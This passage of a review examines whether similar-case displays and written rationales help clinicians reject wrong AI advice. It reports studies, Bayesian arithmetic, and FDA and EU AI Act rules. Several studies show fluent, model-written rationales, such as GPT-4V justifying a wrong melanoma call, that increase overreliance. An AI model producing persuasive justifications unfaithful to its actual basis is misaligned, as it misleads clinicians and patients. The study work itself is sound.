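Similar cases and written reasons also don't show how well the model has performed on similar patients, and its overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, trained a model to predict from admission notes whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. It scored 87.9 on micro-F1, which for a yes-or-no prediction normally equals the percentage of correct answers. But 8,797 of the 9,822 patients in the test data survived, so a program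 that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 89.6% of the time. Unlike such a program, the model did identify some of the patients who died. A clinician would need to know how many deaths it missed and how many of its warnings were false.

### When is a convincing rationale informative?

Suppose a model is correct for 80 of every 100 patients and gives a rationale for each prediction. A clinician finds the rationale convincing for 90% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, so she is convinced in 72 of the 80 correct cases and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The prediction is therefore correct in 72 of the 88 cases where she is convinced, or 82%. She could have put the probability at 80% before reading the rationale, so finding it convincing adds almost no evidence that the prediction is correct.

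Now suppose that the rationale convinces her in only 30% of the cases where the model is wrong. She is convinced in the same 72 cases where the model is right, but in only 6 where it is wrong. The model is therefore right in 72 of the 78 cases where she is convinced, or 92%.

| | Convincing in 80% of wrong cases | Convincing in 30% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced, prediction right | 72 | 72 |
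| Convinced, prediction wrong | 16 | 6 |
| Probability that the prediction is right if she is convinced | 82% | 92% |
| Not convinced, prediction right | 8 | 8 |
| Not convinced, prediction wrong | 4 | 14 |
| Probability that the prediction is right if she is not convinced | 67% | 36% |

The choice of rationale makes a larger difference when the clinician is not convinced. With the less informative rationale, the prediction is still right two times out of three, so her doubts are a weak reason to reject it. The prediction is more likely wrong than right if she doubts the more informative rationale.

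Both results follow from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of predictions that are right, a is the share of right cases in which the rationale convinces, and b is the share of wrong cases in which it convinces, then

P(right | convinced) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The rule is easier to apply with odds. The odds that the prediction is right start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and being convinced multiplies them by a/b. In the first example a/b is 1.125, so the odds become 4.5 to 1. In the second it is 3, so they become 12 to 1. If a and b are equal, even a well-written rationale gives no information about whether the prediction is right.

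Making rationales more persuasive therefore does little good by itself. If the rationale in the first example convinced the clinician in every right case and still convinced her in 80% of the wrong ones, the probability would rise only to 83%. Better writing will probably also increase b, which may erase even that small gain. Lowering b is more useful, and specific claims can help. When a prediction is wrong, a rationale that names a visible finding often has to describe something that isn't there or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a careful reader can catch either fault.

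The values of a and b depend on the reader as well as the text. A radiologist who looks for the lung edge will have a lower b than a tired colleague who reads only the sentence. Experiments on how often physicians accept right and wrong advice estimate closely related quantities. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the model is right for only half of patients with emphysema, then with a and b unchanged, an explanation that convinces the reader raises the probability that the model is right to 53% in the first example and 75% in the second. The clinician would need the model's record on such patients to know that 92% was the wrong figure.

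The same arithmetic applies to systems that cite their evidence. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which uses a language model and specialised tools to rank possible rare diseases and links its reasoning to medical sources that a physician can open. When clinical experts checked the reasoning chains by hand, agreement was 95.4%. In tests that described patients by standard symptom terms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases, nearly 24 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. That is a strong result for such hard diagnoses, but it still leaves many patients with a well-referenced but wrong diagnosis at the top of the list.

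If 95.4% of those same cases had chains that passed the experts' check, a passing chain could raise the probability that the first diagnosis is correct from 57.2% to at most 59.9%, and only if every failed chain belonged to a wrong diagnosis. The two percentages come from different evaluations, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why citation accuracy and diagnostic accuracy need to be measured separately. The links may still help a physician reject a diagnosis, for instance if a source describes a disease that begins in infancy and her patient first became ill at 40.

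### What do clinicians say they want?

Hou and Wang used their mortality model to ask 32 clinicians which explanations they preferred. About 78% of the participants were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were physicians. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation:

- words highlighted by LIME, a method that alters the text and estimates how much each word affects the prediction
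- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights
- the three most similar past patients who had the predicted outcome
- written reasons for and against the prediction, generated by GPT-4.

Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, 12 ranked LIME first, and none ranked the attention highlights first. Participants also rated the written reasons the easiest to understand and the most reasonable. Similar patients were the least popular choice for real clinical use, and 14 participants thought they could be improved, for example by matching more closely on the patient's main complaint. Yet more participants said that similar patients increased trust than said so of either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang recommend combining written reasons with similar patients or other evidence, because the reasons alone had no evidence behind them.

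These preferences are useful for designing a display, but they are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps anyone catch a mistake. GPT-4 wrote its reasons after receiving the admission note and a predicted outcome, which it had not produced itself. Fifteen participants called the written reasons accurate, but the researchers used "accurate" to mean that an explanation matched clinicians' expectations, which makes it a measure of plausibility. A filter kept only similar patients with the same outcome, which hides contrary cases. The researchers also checked the examples beforehand to make sure they contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant.

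The attention highlights were the only explanation taken directly from inside the predicting model, and participants found them the least reasonable and the hardest to understand. Twenty-one participants complained of irrelevant highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with". DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what determined a prediction. Still, a developer who chose the explanation participants liked best would have chosen one written by a different model from the one that made the prediction.

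Interviews with intensive-care staff suggest that many care more about the prediction than the explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition triggers a hospital alarm. Six of the 14 indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve linked trust to agreement between the tool and their own thinking. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

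The interviewers also showed the participants two patients, each with two explanations of the same alert from different methods. For one patient, only one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. These disagreements did not trouble the participants much, because they would examine the patient whatever the explanation. But Rahman and colleagues had deliberately chosen cases in which the alert was right, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would use a strange explanation as a clue to a false alarm.

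Some clinicians in both studies asked how certain the model was. One Australian doctor wanted "shades of confidence" rather than just a score. They were asking about the model's reliability, which neither a case nor a rationale can establish. Printing "91% confident" would establish it only if someone had checked that about 91% of predictions with that score were right.

### US law and the right to skip device regulation

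In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can help decide whether the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
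2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The guidance is not legally binding, and its current version dates from 29 January 2026.

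Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so no explanation can exempt a program that analyses medical images. The pneumothorax, mole and mammography models are therefore all devices, as are models that analyse EEGs. The type of input rules them out, however easily a clinician can check the output. A radiologist can verify a lung edge in seconds, while a physician may struggle to check a risk score computed from hundreds of entries in a record, but only the software that computes the risk score can qualify for the exemption.

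In one of the guidance's examples, a program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for her to revise. If the program meets the other criteria and only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under the agency's oversight. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey (2026) reports that the researcher Bill Lotter expects little change for traditional radiology software, although the guidance may make it easier to use language models.

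For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends meeting the fourth criterion by giving the clinician information about what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built and validated it, and which patients the data came from. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Several of these items are relevant to the model's reliability, which a case and a rationale do not establish.

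The guidance includes an acceptable example that resembles a display of similar cases. In this example, a program suggests follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease based on the patient's age and daily steps. It compares the patient's activity with that of people of similar age and disease severity, and it reports how many days of step data are missing.

Another example is a program that reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its labelling describes its purpose and users. The FDA still treats it as a device because the clinician can't see which inputs it uses, whether the training data represent her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

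That last objection comes close to a demand for faithfulness. If a second model writes a sensible reason after the prediction, as GPT-4 did in Hou and Wang's survey, the clinician can review that reason, but it is not the basis for the recommendation. The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion do not include a test of whether the stated variables changed the output, so a vendor could list medically plausible variables in good faith and be wrong about what its model used.

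The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a device even if it explains every alert. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the previous guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and the FDA has still not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. In August 2026, the FDA also asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, so its approach to software that writes its own rationales may change.

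### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. It does not exempt software just because a clinician can review it. Annex III separately lists particular uses of AI, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Three of the Act's articles deal most directly with explanations.

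| Article | What it requires | Date for diagnostic medical devices | Date for uses listed in Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and override it | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
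| 86 | An explanation, on request, for a person whom certain decisions seriously affect | Not covered unless the use is also in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 covers some of the claims that a clinician can't check on the screen. It requires the instructions to describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients, as well as any technical means the system has of explaining its output. It does not require similar cases or a written rationale for each prediction, and it sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, so a hospital could not meet that article's purpose simply by having a physician review persuasive explanations.

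The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Developers therefore still lack an agreed standard for sufficient transparency.

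If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The European Commission may limit particular duties where medical device law already provides equivalent protection.

Article 86 serves patients rather than clinicians. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient would usually have no claim under this article if a diagnostic program missed their pneumothorax, but might have one if an emergency triage program ranked them too low.

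It is unclear when this right starts to apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a patient could use the right before then. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might be able to provide both by describing how its staff used the triage score, even if it did not know which features of the patient's record produced the score.

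## Do similar cases help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Similar cases can help a clinician reject wrong advice if she notices that they do not resemble her patient, or that patients who do resemble hers had a different diagnosis. They can also make her more likely to accept it, because three films labelled "pneumothorax" may make a wrong suggestion look well supported. Researchers call following a model's wrong advice "overreliance".

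To detect either effect, an experiment has to compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus similar cases, and report results separately for wrong predictions. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can rise even when clinicians reject no errors. If a clinician is right about 60 of 100 patients on her own and the model is right about 80, copying every prediction raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

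Few researchers have tested case displays this way. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, surveyed 486 studies of prototype methods in medical imaging and analysed 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 offered explanations based on cases or parts of images, and four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Recent experiments with physicians have often left cases out. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared visual and written explanations, found that about half of physicians trusted false diagnoses, and left example-based explanations to future work. A 2026 dermatology experiment, described in the next section with the written rationales, did include a group that saw similar images.

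### Gains with prototypes on the screen

The largest reported gain comes from ProtoPMed-EEG, the prototype model for brain recordings. In the 2024 user study, Barnett and colleagues asked eight people who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, to classify the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Each participant had the model's help in only one session, chosen at random. In that session, they saw one comparable prototype and a bar chart of the model's predictions for each recording.

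Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight users improved. They also took longer with help, at 32 seconds per recording instead of 25. But users never had the bar chart without the prototype, so the chart alone might have produced some or all of the 24-point gain.

The users did not simply copy the chart. Everyone saw the same predictions for a given recording, so users who always chose the tallest bar would have agreed every time, but two users agreed on only 62% of recordings on average. It is unclear whether they departed from the chart when it was wrong, because the article gives no separate accuracy for recordings that the model misclassified. There may have been few of these, since the researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and such recordings are probably easier for a model too.

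*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, adds the missing comparison by testing a prototype-based model that estimates how far along a pregnancy is from a fetal ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate plus prototypes, which the program displayed as images with heat maps.

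| Stage | Average error | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days | 73% |

The error fell by 9.2 days, and the estimate alone accounts for 7.8 of them. The remaining 1.4 days could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Practice may also have contributed, because the prototypes always came last.

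Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether participants relied on the model at the right times. They judged reliance by whether the model's estimate or the participant's first estimate was closer to the truth, regardless of the final estimate. Suppose the true age is 200 days and a sonographer first estimates 220. If the model estimates 205, moving towards it is appropriate reliance and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the model estimates 230, ignoring it is appropriate and moving towards it is over-reliance.

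Participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of estimates without prototypes and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With prototypes, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is unsurprising, since the model's average error was only 9.4 days and ignoring it was usually a mistake. Participants also estimated age by eye, which they don't do in practice. A task in which clinicians and the model were closer in accuracy would better test whether prototypes help people reject bad advice.

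Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One person agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the prototypes and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants' errors grew. Those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand predicted who would benefit, though with ten participants they could have detected only a strong predictor.

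Participants' confidence rose slightly when they saw the prototypes, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the model did not. Some found the explanations confusing, and others noticed that the model judged the images differently from a clinician. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch lowered some people's trust. Such doubts would be useful if they arose mainly when the model was wrong, but appropriate reliance changed only slightly, so there is little evidence that they did.

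### What happens when the advice is wrong

A randomized experiment conducted in 2022 and published in 2024 directly tested the effect of wrong advice on 220 physicians practising in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each read eight chest radiographs and received advice from what the researchers described as an AI tool as good as an expert. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two, chosen at random.

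Some physicians saw marked regions, which were boxes drawn on the patient's radiograph. Others saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the patient's image similar to it. The table shows how often physicians gave the right diagnosis.

| Advice | Marked regions | Prototype image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The marked-region group did clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the prototype group did 2.5 percentage points better, but the result was too uncertain to establish a difference. Treating each reading as independent gives a rough 95% interval from about 6 points worse with prototypes to about 11 points better. Which group did better also varied between radiographs. With wrong advice about a normal film, 39% of the prototype group and 21% of the marked-region group were right,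 but for a rib fracture the figures were 6% and 22%.

The correctness of the advice affected physicians' diagnoses far more than the display did. One radiograph showed a pneumothorax on the right. When the advice was correct, 153 of 158 physicians diagnosed it. When the advice was pneumonia, only 15 of 57 did, and the result was almost the same for both displays. No diagnoses were recorded before the advice appeared, so it is unclear how many physicians would have recognised the pneumothorax on their own.

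By a rough estimate from these results, a physician's acceptance was only weak evidence that the advice was right. In the prototype group, physicians accepted about 85% of right advice and at most 74% of wrong advice, since 74% is the share who gave any wrong diagnosis. The ratio of these rates is about 1.15, close to the ratio for the less informative rationale in the earlier example. The ratio for marked regions was only slightly higher, at about 1.2.

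Pooling all the readings would hide this weakness. Overall, physicians were right 76% of the time with marked regions and 71% with prototypes, partly because three quarters of the advice was right. Assuming the observed differences are exact, prototypes would give better overall results only if more than three quarters of the advice were wrong, and no hospital would use such a tool. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians using a retrieval-based language model, recommends reporting results separately for cases where the system is wrong.

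Radiologists, not a model, prepared the advice and explanations in the radiograph experiment. They drew tighter boxes and chose more classic examples when the stated confidence was high. This made the two displays comparable, but it also meant the experiment tested ways of presenting explanations whose content an expert had made sensible. A real model's prototype for a wrong prediction might look absurd and make the physician suspicious, or it might look more convincing than the radiologists' choice.

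The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is how much the final diagnosis agreed or disagreed with the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a large positive value, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and slow decisions give values near zero. Simple trust was higher with marked regions than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe simple trust as "reliance without verification" and warn that marked regions could increase overreliance.

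That warning is reasonable, but simple trust is a poor measure of whether physicians checked the advice. When most physicians follow the advice, a display can raise average simple trust just by making them faster. Physicians spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice with marked regions and 24 seconds with prototypes, with similar accuracy. Some of the saved time may reflect easier checking, because a marked region shows physicians where to look, while a prototype requires them to compare two whole films. Eye tracking, or a record of which parts of the image physicians enlarged, would be better evidence of checking.

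### Displays with cases for competing diagnoses

Like same-label filtering, a typical film of the suggested diagnosis gives the clinician no example of another diagnosis to compare. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search tool designed with three pathologists, who wanted to see the most similar images from each plausible diagnosis. One described this as a safety net of "what else could this look like?"

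In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested a display of similar cases without any diagnosis from the model. Sixteen orthopaedists looked at 18 spine X-rays and decided whether each showed a vertebral fracture. After each first answer, the program displayed three past X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. Two were the most similar cases with the same diagnosis the doctor had chosen, and one was the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

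| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 222 | 5 |
| Wrong | 11 | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The published test treats the first and final answers as unrelated samples. A test that uses only the 16 changed answers, 11 of which were corrections, gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is also not significant. After doctors saw the similar cases, 50 of the 61 initial errors remained. The doctors might have made some of the 11 corrections by looking again without the cases, and the study had no group that did this.

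Six of the ten specialists improved, but none of the six residents (doctors still in training) did, even though the residents rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. A hospital that judged the display by its residents' ratings would therefore have been misled about who benefited. Among all the doctors, confidence rose about twice as often as it fell.

Two X-rays show how similar cases could do harm. One had a fracture that is hard to see on a plain film, and its closest matches were labelled as having none. The other had no fracture, but its closest match did. Cabitza and colleagues note that missing a fracture is the more serious error, because the patient may go untreated, whereas a false alarm would usually lead to a scan that corrects it.

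The two-to-one layout may also have kept some doctors from changing their minds. In the earlier example, the mole's five nearest cases were two melanomas and three nevi. A doctor who first answered "melanoma" would see two melanomas and one nevus, while one who first answered "nevus" would see two nevi and one melanoma. Each doctor would therefore see more cases that supported their first answer than cases that didn't. Showing one case for each diagnosis would avoid this.

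The Cabitza study gave doctors no verdict to over-rely on. It therefore tested whether cases help doctors correct themselves, and the result may not apply when the screen also displays a confident prediction.

People may dislike seeing a counterexample even when it would be useful. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, asked 89 people, mostly with a background in science or engineering, to rate explanations of a program that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Some explanations showed only the most similar past case, and others added a counterexample, which was the most similar case with the opposite result. Participants found the explanation more convincing without the counterexample and reported more trust in the program's future decisions.

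About half of the program's predictions were wrong, so lower trust may have been appropriate. Participants did not have to accept or reject the predictions, and the published comparison does not show whether the counterexample lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones. Gates and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues that included hospital admission for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. Its participants found counterexamples useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong, but the counterexamples made little difference overall.

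### Using neighbours to introduce the model

Similar cases may also help clinicians before they start to rely on a model. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, studied a neural network that judges how well stroke survivors perform an arm exercise. Their program finds the training cases nearest to a new patient and plots them on a map of the embeddings. For each neighbour, the therapist can see that patient's condition, how well the model performed and how closely therapists agreed on the assessment.

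Unlike an ordinary set of similar cases, this display shows whether the model was right about each patient. If the model was wrong about four of the five nearest patients, a therapist has a direct reason to doubt its next prediction, even if she can't tell why the patients are similar. Five patients are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but they may reveal a group of similar patients for whom the model is often wrong.

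Sixteen therapists used two versions of the system, one with the neighbours and one without. Both versions listed the movement features that mattered most to the prediction. With each version, every therapist assessed eight patients before and after seeing the model's output, which was right for four patients and wrong for four. The table gives the therapists' F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

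| Model's output | Features only, before → after | Features and neighbours, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| Wrong | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |

Wrong outputs lowered the therapists' score by 11 points without the neighbours and by 7 points with them. Lee and colleagues take the smaller drop as evidence of less overreliance. But the therapists scored 7 points higher on the patients in the neighbour condition before they saw the model's output, so the two sets of assessments may have differed in difficulty. The paper reports no test of whether the two drops differ reliably.

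The effect looks even smaller when measured by the share of correct decisions. Therapists made the right decision 88.9% of the time without the neighbours and 89.6% with them. Each of the 16 therapists made eight final assessments in each condition, so the difference of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one assessment out of 128. The paper's discussion gives the difference as 2.7 points, which does not match its table.

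Therapists worked faster when they saw similar cases, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60, although some found the interactive parts confusing. Lee and colleagues introduced the similar cases and the model's record on them together, so even a clear benefit would not have shown which one the therapists used. The idea deserves a larger trial, preferably with one group that sees only the similar cases and another that also sees the model's record.

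### Letting the clinician change what counts as similar

In every display so far, the program determines which cases count as similar. SMILY, a search tool that Cai and colleagues built in 2019, lets a pathologist change those criteria. She can crop the image to one gland, mark results that resemble what she is looking for, or move a slider for a named feature such as fused glands, which help distinguish grades of prostate cancer. SMILY retrieves past images with their diagnoses but does not suggest a diagnosis itself.

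The sliders work by moving the query to another place among the embeddings. Pathologists first label images that do and do not show fused glands. A simple classifier then learns a boundary between the two groups, and the direction at right angles to that boundary, v, represents "more fused". If q is the embedding of the patient's image, setting the slider to 0.5 gives a new query:

q′ = q + 0.5v

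SMILY then retrieves the images nearest to q′. About 20 labelled images were enough to learn a direction close to the one learned from the full set of 100. Pathologists who compared results without knowing which search had produced them judged that the slider had increased the intended feature in 99% of cases. But at its highest setting, the slider for fused glands also returned some images of harmless connective tissue, because small dots in that tissue look like tightly fused glands.

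Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary similar-image search for the other three. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 versus 3.7) and the system more capable (6.0 versus 4.7). All 12 preferred SMILY, but Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.55). With only three images per person for each tool, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it remains unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

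The pathologists' behaviour is more informative than their ratings. When a search kept returning an unexpected diagnosis, some wondered whether the program had made a mistake or they had missed something. They tested this by cropping out the part of the image they suspected was misleading the search, then searching again. If the unexpected diagnosis disappears, the cropped area probably accounted for it, and the pathologist can judge whether that area matters medically. With a fixed display, a radiologist can only notice that the retrieved films contain chest drains. If she could crop out the drain and search again, she would see whether it had affected the retrieval, but not whether it had affected a separate classifier's score.

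The same controls let a clinician search until the results agree with her. Some pathologists became more confident as each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, but this would also happen if they were steering the search towards that diagnosis. One worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation". Cai and colleagues found no sign that diagnoses got worse, but they suggest that the tool point out refinements the user has not tried and alert her when a refinement strengthens the evidence for a diagnosis she is not considering.

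## Do written rationales help clinicians reject wrong advice?

A specific written rationale gives clinicians claims to check, but a fluent one can persuade them to accept a mistake. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how people respond to rationales for wrong advice. One suggests that rationales mislead lay people but not physicians, and the other suggests that they help radiologists catch errors, though both conclusions about clinicians are less secure than they appear.

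### Lay people with four kinds of display

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Each lay participant classified 12 photographs of moles as melanoma or nevus. A classifier gave its prediction and its confidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see this prediction alone or with a heat map, three similar training images or a written rationale. All the similar images had the predicted label, so participants did not see similar cases with the other label.

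GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationale. The researchers gave it the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis.

For every participant, 10 of the 12 predictions were right and 2 were wrong. Some participants answered once on their own and again after seeing the advice. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

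| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article about the published version, repeats the two figures for rationales and the 14.6-point fall for the prediction alone.

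The displays have the same order in every column. Displays that helped more when the advice was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they only made people follow the classifier more often. A display that helped people tell right advice from wrong would have raised the figures in the first column without increasing the losses in the second.

As in the radiograph experiment, overall accuracy hides this problem. If the changes in the table stayed the same, overall accuracy would be higher with rationales than with the prediction alone whenever more than about 58% of the advice was right. Almost any tool worth using would exceed that threshold.

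The extra harm from rationales is less certain than it appears in the table. After statistical adjustment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more with a rationale than with the prediction alone (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3). The gap between rationales and similar images is smaller and even less certain. In Xu and colleagues' data, wrong advice lowered accuracy slightly more with similar images than with the prediction alone, although they suggest that similar images may be safer for the public because such images encourage people to compare.

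One of the misleading rationales concerned a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had called a melanoma. GPT-4V went through the usual warning signs and wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A reader who checked the photograph could well have agreed, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included made-up signs and more often included signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

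Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, but their agreement was only fair to moderate. When the advice was right, low-quality rationales still helped lay people more than other low-quality explanations, by 9.2 points over similar images and 11.7 over heat maps. Participants therefore benefited from following the advice rather than from sound content in the rationales. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic rationales more convincing.

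When the advice was wrong, participants' confidence also matched their accuracy less well with a rationale than without one. Zewe describes people as more confident in their wrong answers. A patient who is confident in a wrong answer might not seek a second opinion.

### Could the physicians' accuracy have fallen much?

The 153 physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses for each, with an auto-complete that covered 445 diseases. Most images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. On average, the advice was right for 9.5 of the 12 images.

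Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. The estimated effects ranged from 0 to 2.1 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the model's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall".

However, the physicians diagnosed only 11.5% of images correctly before they saw any advice, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21.1 points, as it did among lay people. The correlations that Xu and colleagues report imply that only about 25 physicians answered first and then saw rationales. These physicians would have received wrong advice on about 60 images, and at 11.5% accuracy, their first diagnosis would have been right for about seven of them.

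Accuracy is also a poor measure of overreliance in this task. A physician might first diagnose eczema in a patient with Lyme disease, then change her answer to psoriasis when the model wrongly suggests it. Her accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. Lay participants had only two options, so any switch to a wrong prediction replaced a right answer. To test whether physicians resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to report how often the physicians' final diagnoses matched the model's wrong suggestions.

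The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. With help, their first diagnosis was right for about 33% of images, while the model was right for about 79%. By a rough calculation, they put the correct diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where the model had suggested it. People who often pass over a model's suggestions will reject many of its errors even if they can't tell which suggestions are wrong. Some physicians listed the advice second or third, since their accuracy across all three diagnoses rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

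Xu and colleagues offer further evidence for the value of expertise. They gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the model was right. This definition works fairly well for lay people, for whom a wrong answer to a wrongly classified mole always agrees with the model. In the physicians' task, it also includes people who could not make the diagnosis. A physician who ignored all the advice and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get two images wrong 78% of the time, and would count as deferential if those were the two on which the model erred. The students' higher rate may therefore partly reflect weaker dermatology skills rather than greater trust in the model.

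The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before seeing advice. Among lay people, deferential participants were initially right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. The definition of deference would produce some of this gap even if everyone relied on the model equally, although it is plausible that people who know less rely on a model more.

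The physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a rationale. The 95% interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with rationales to 4.4 points better, so the experiment can't show whether rationales reduced the benefit of the advice. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but this is true only of the averages.

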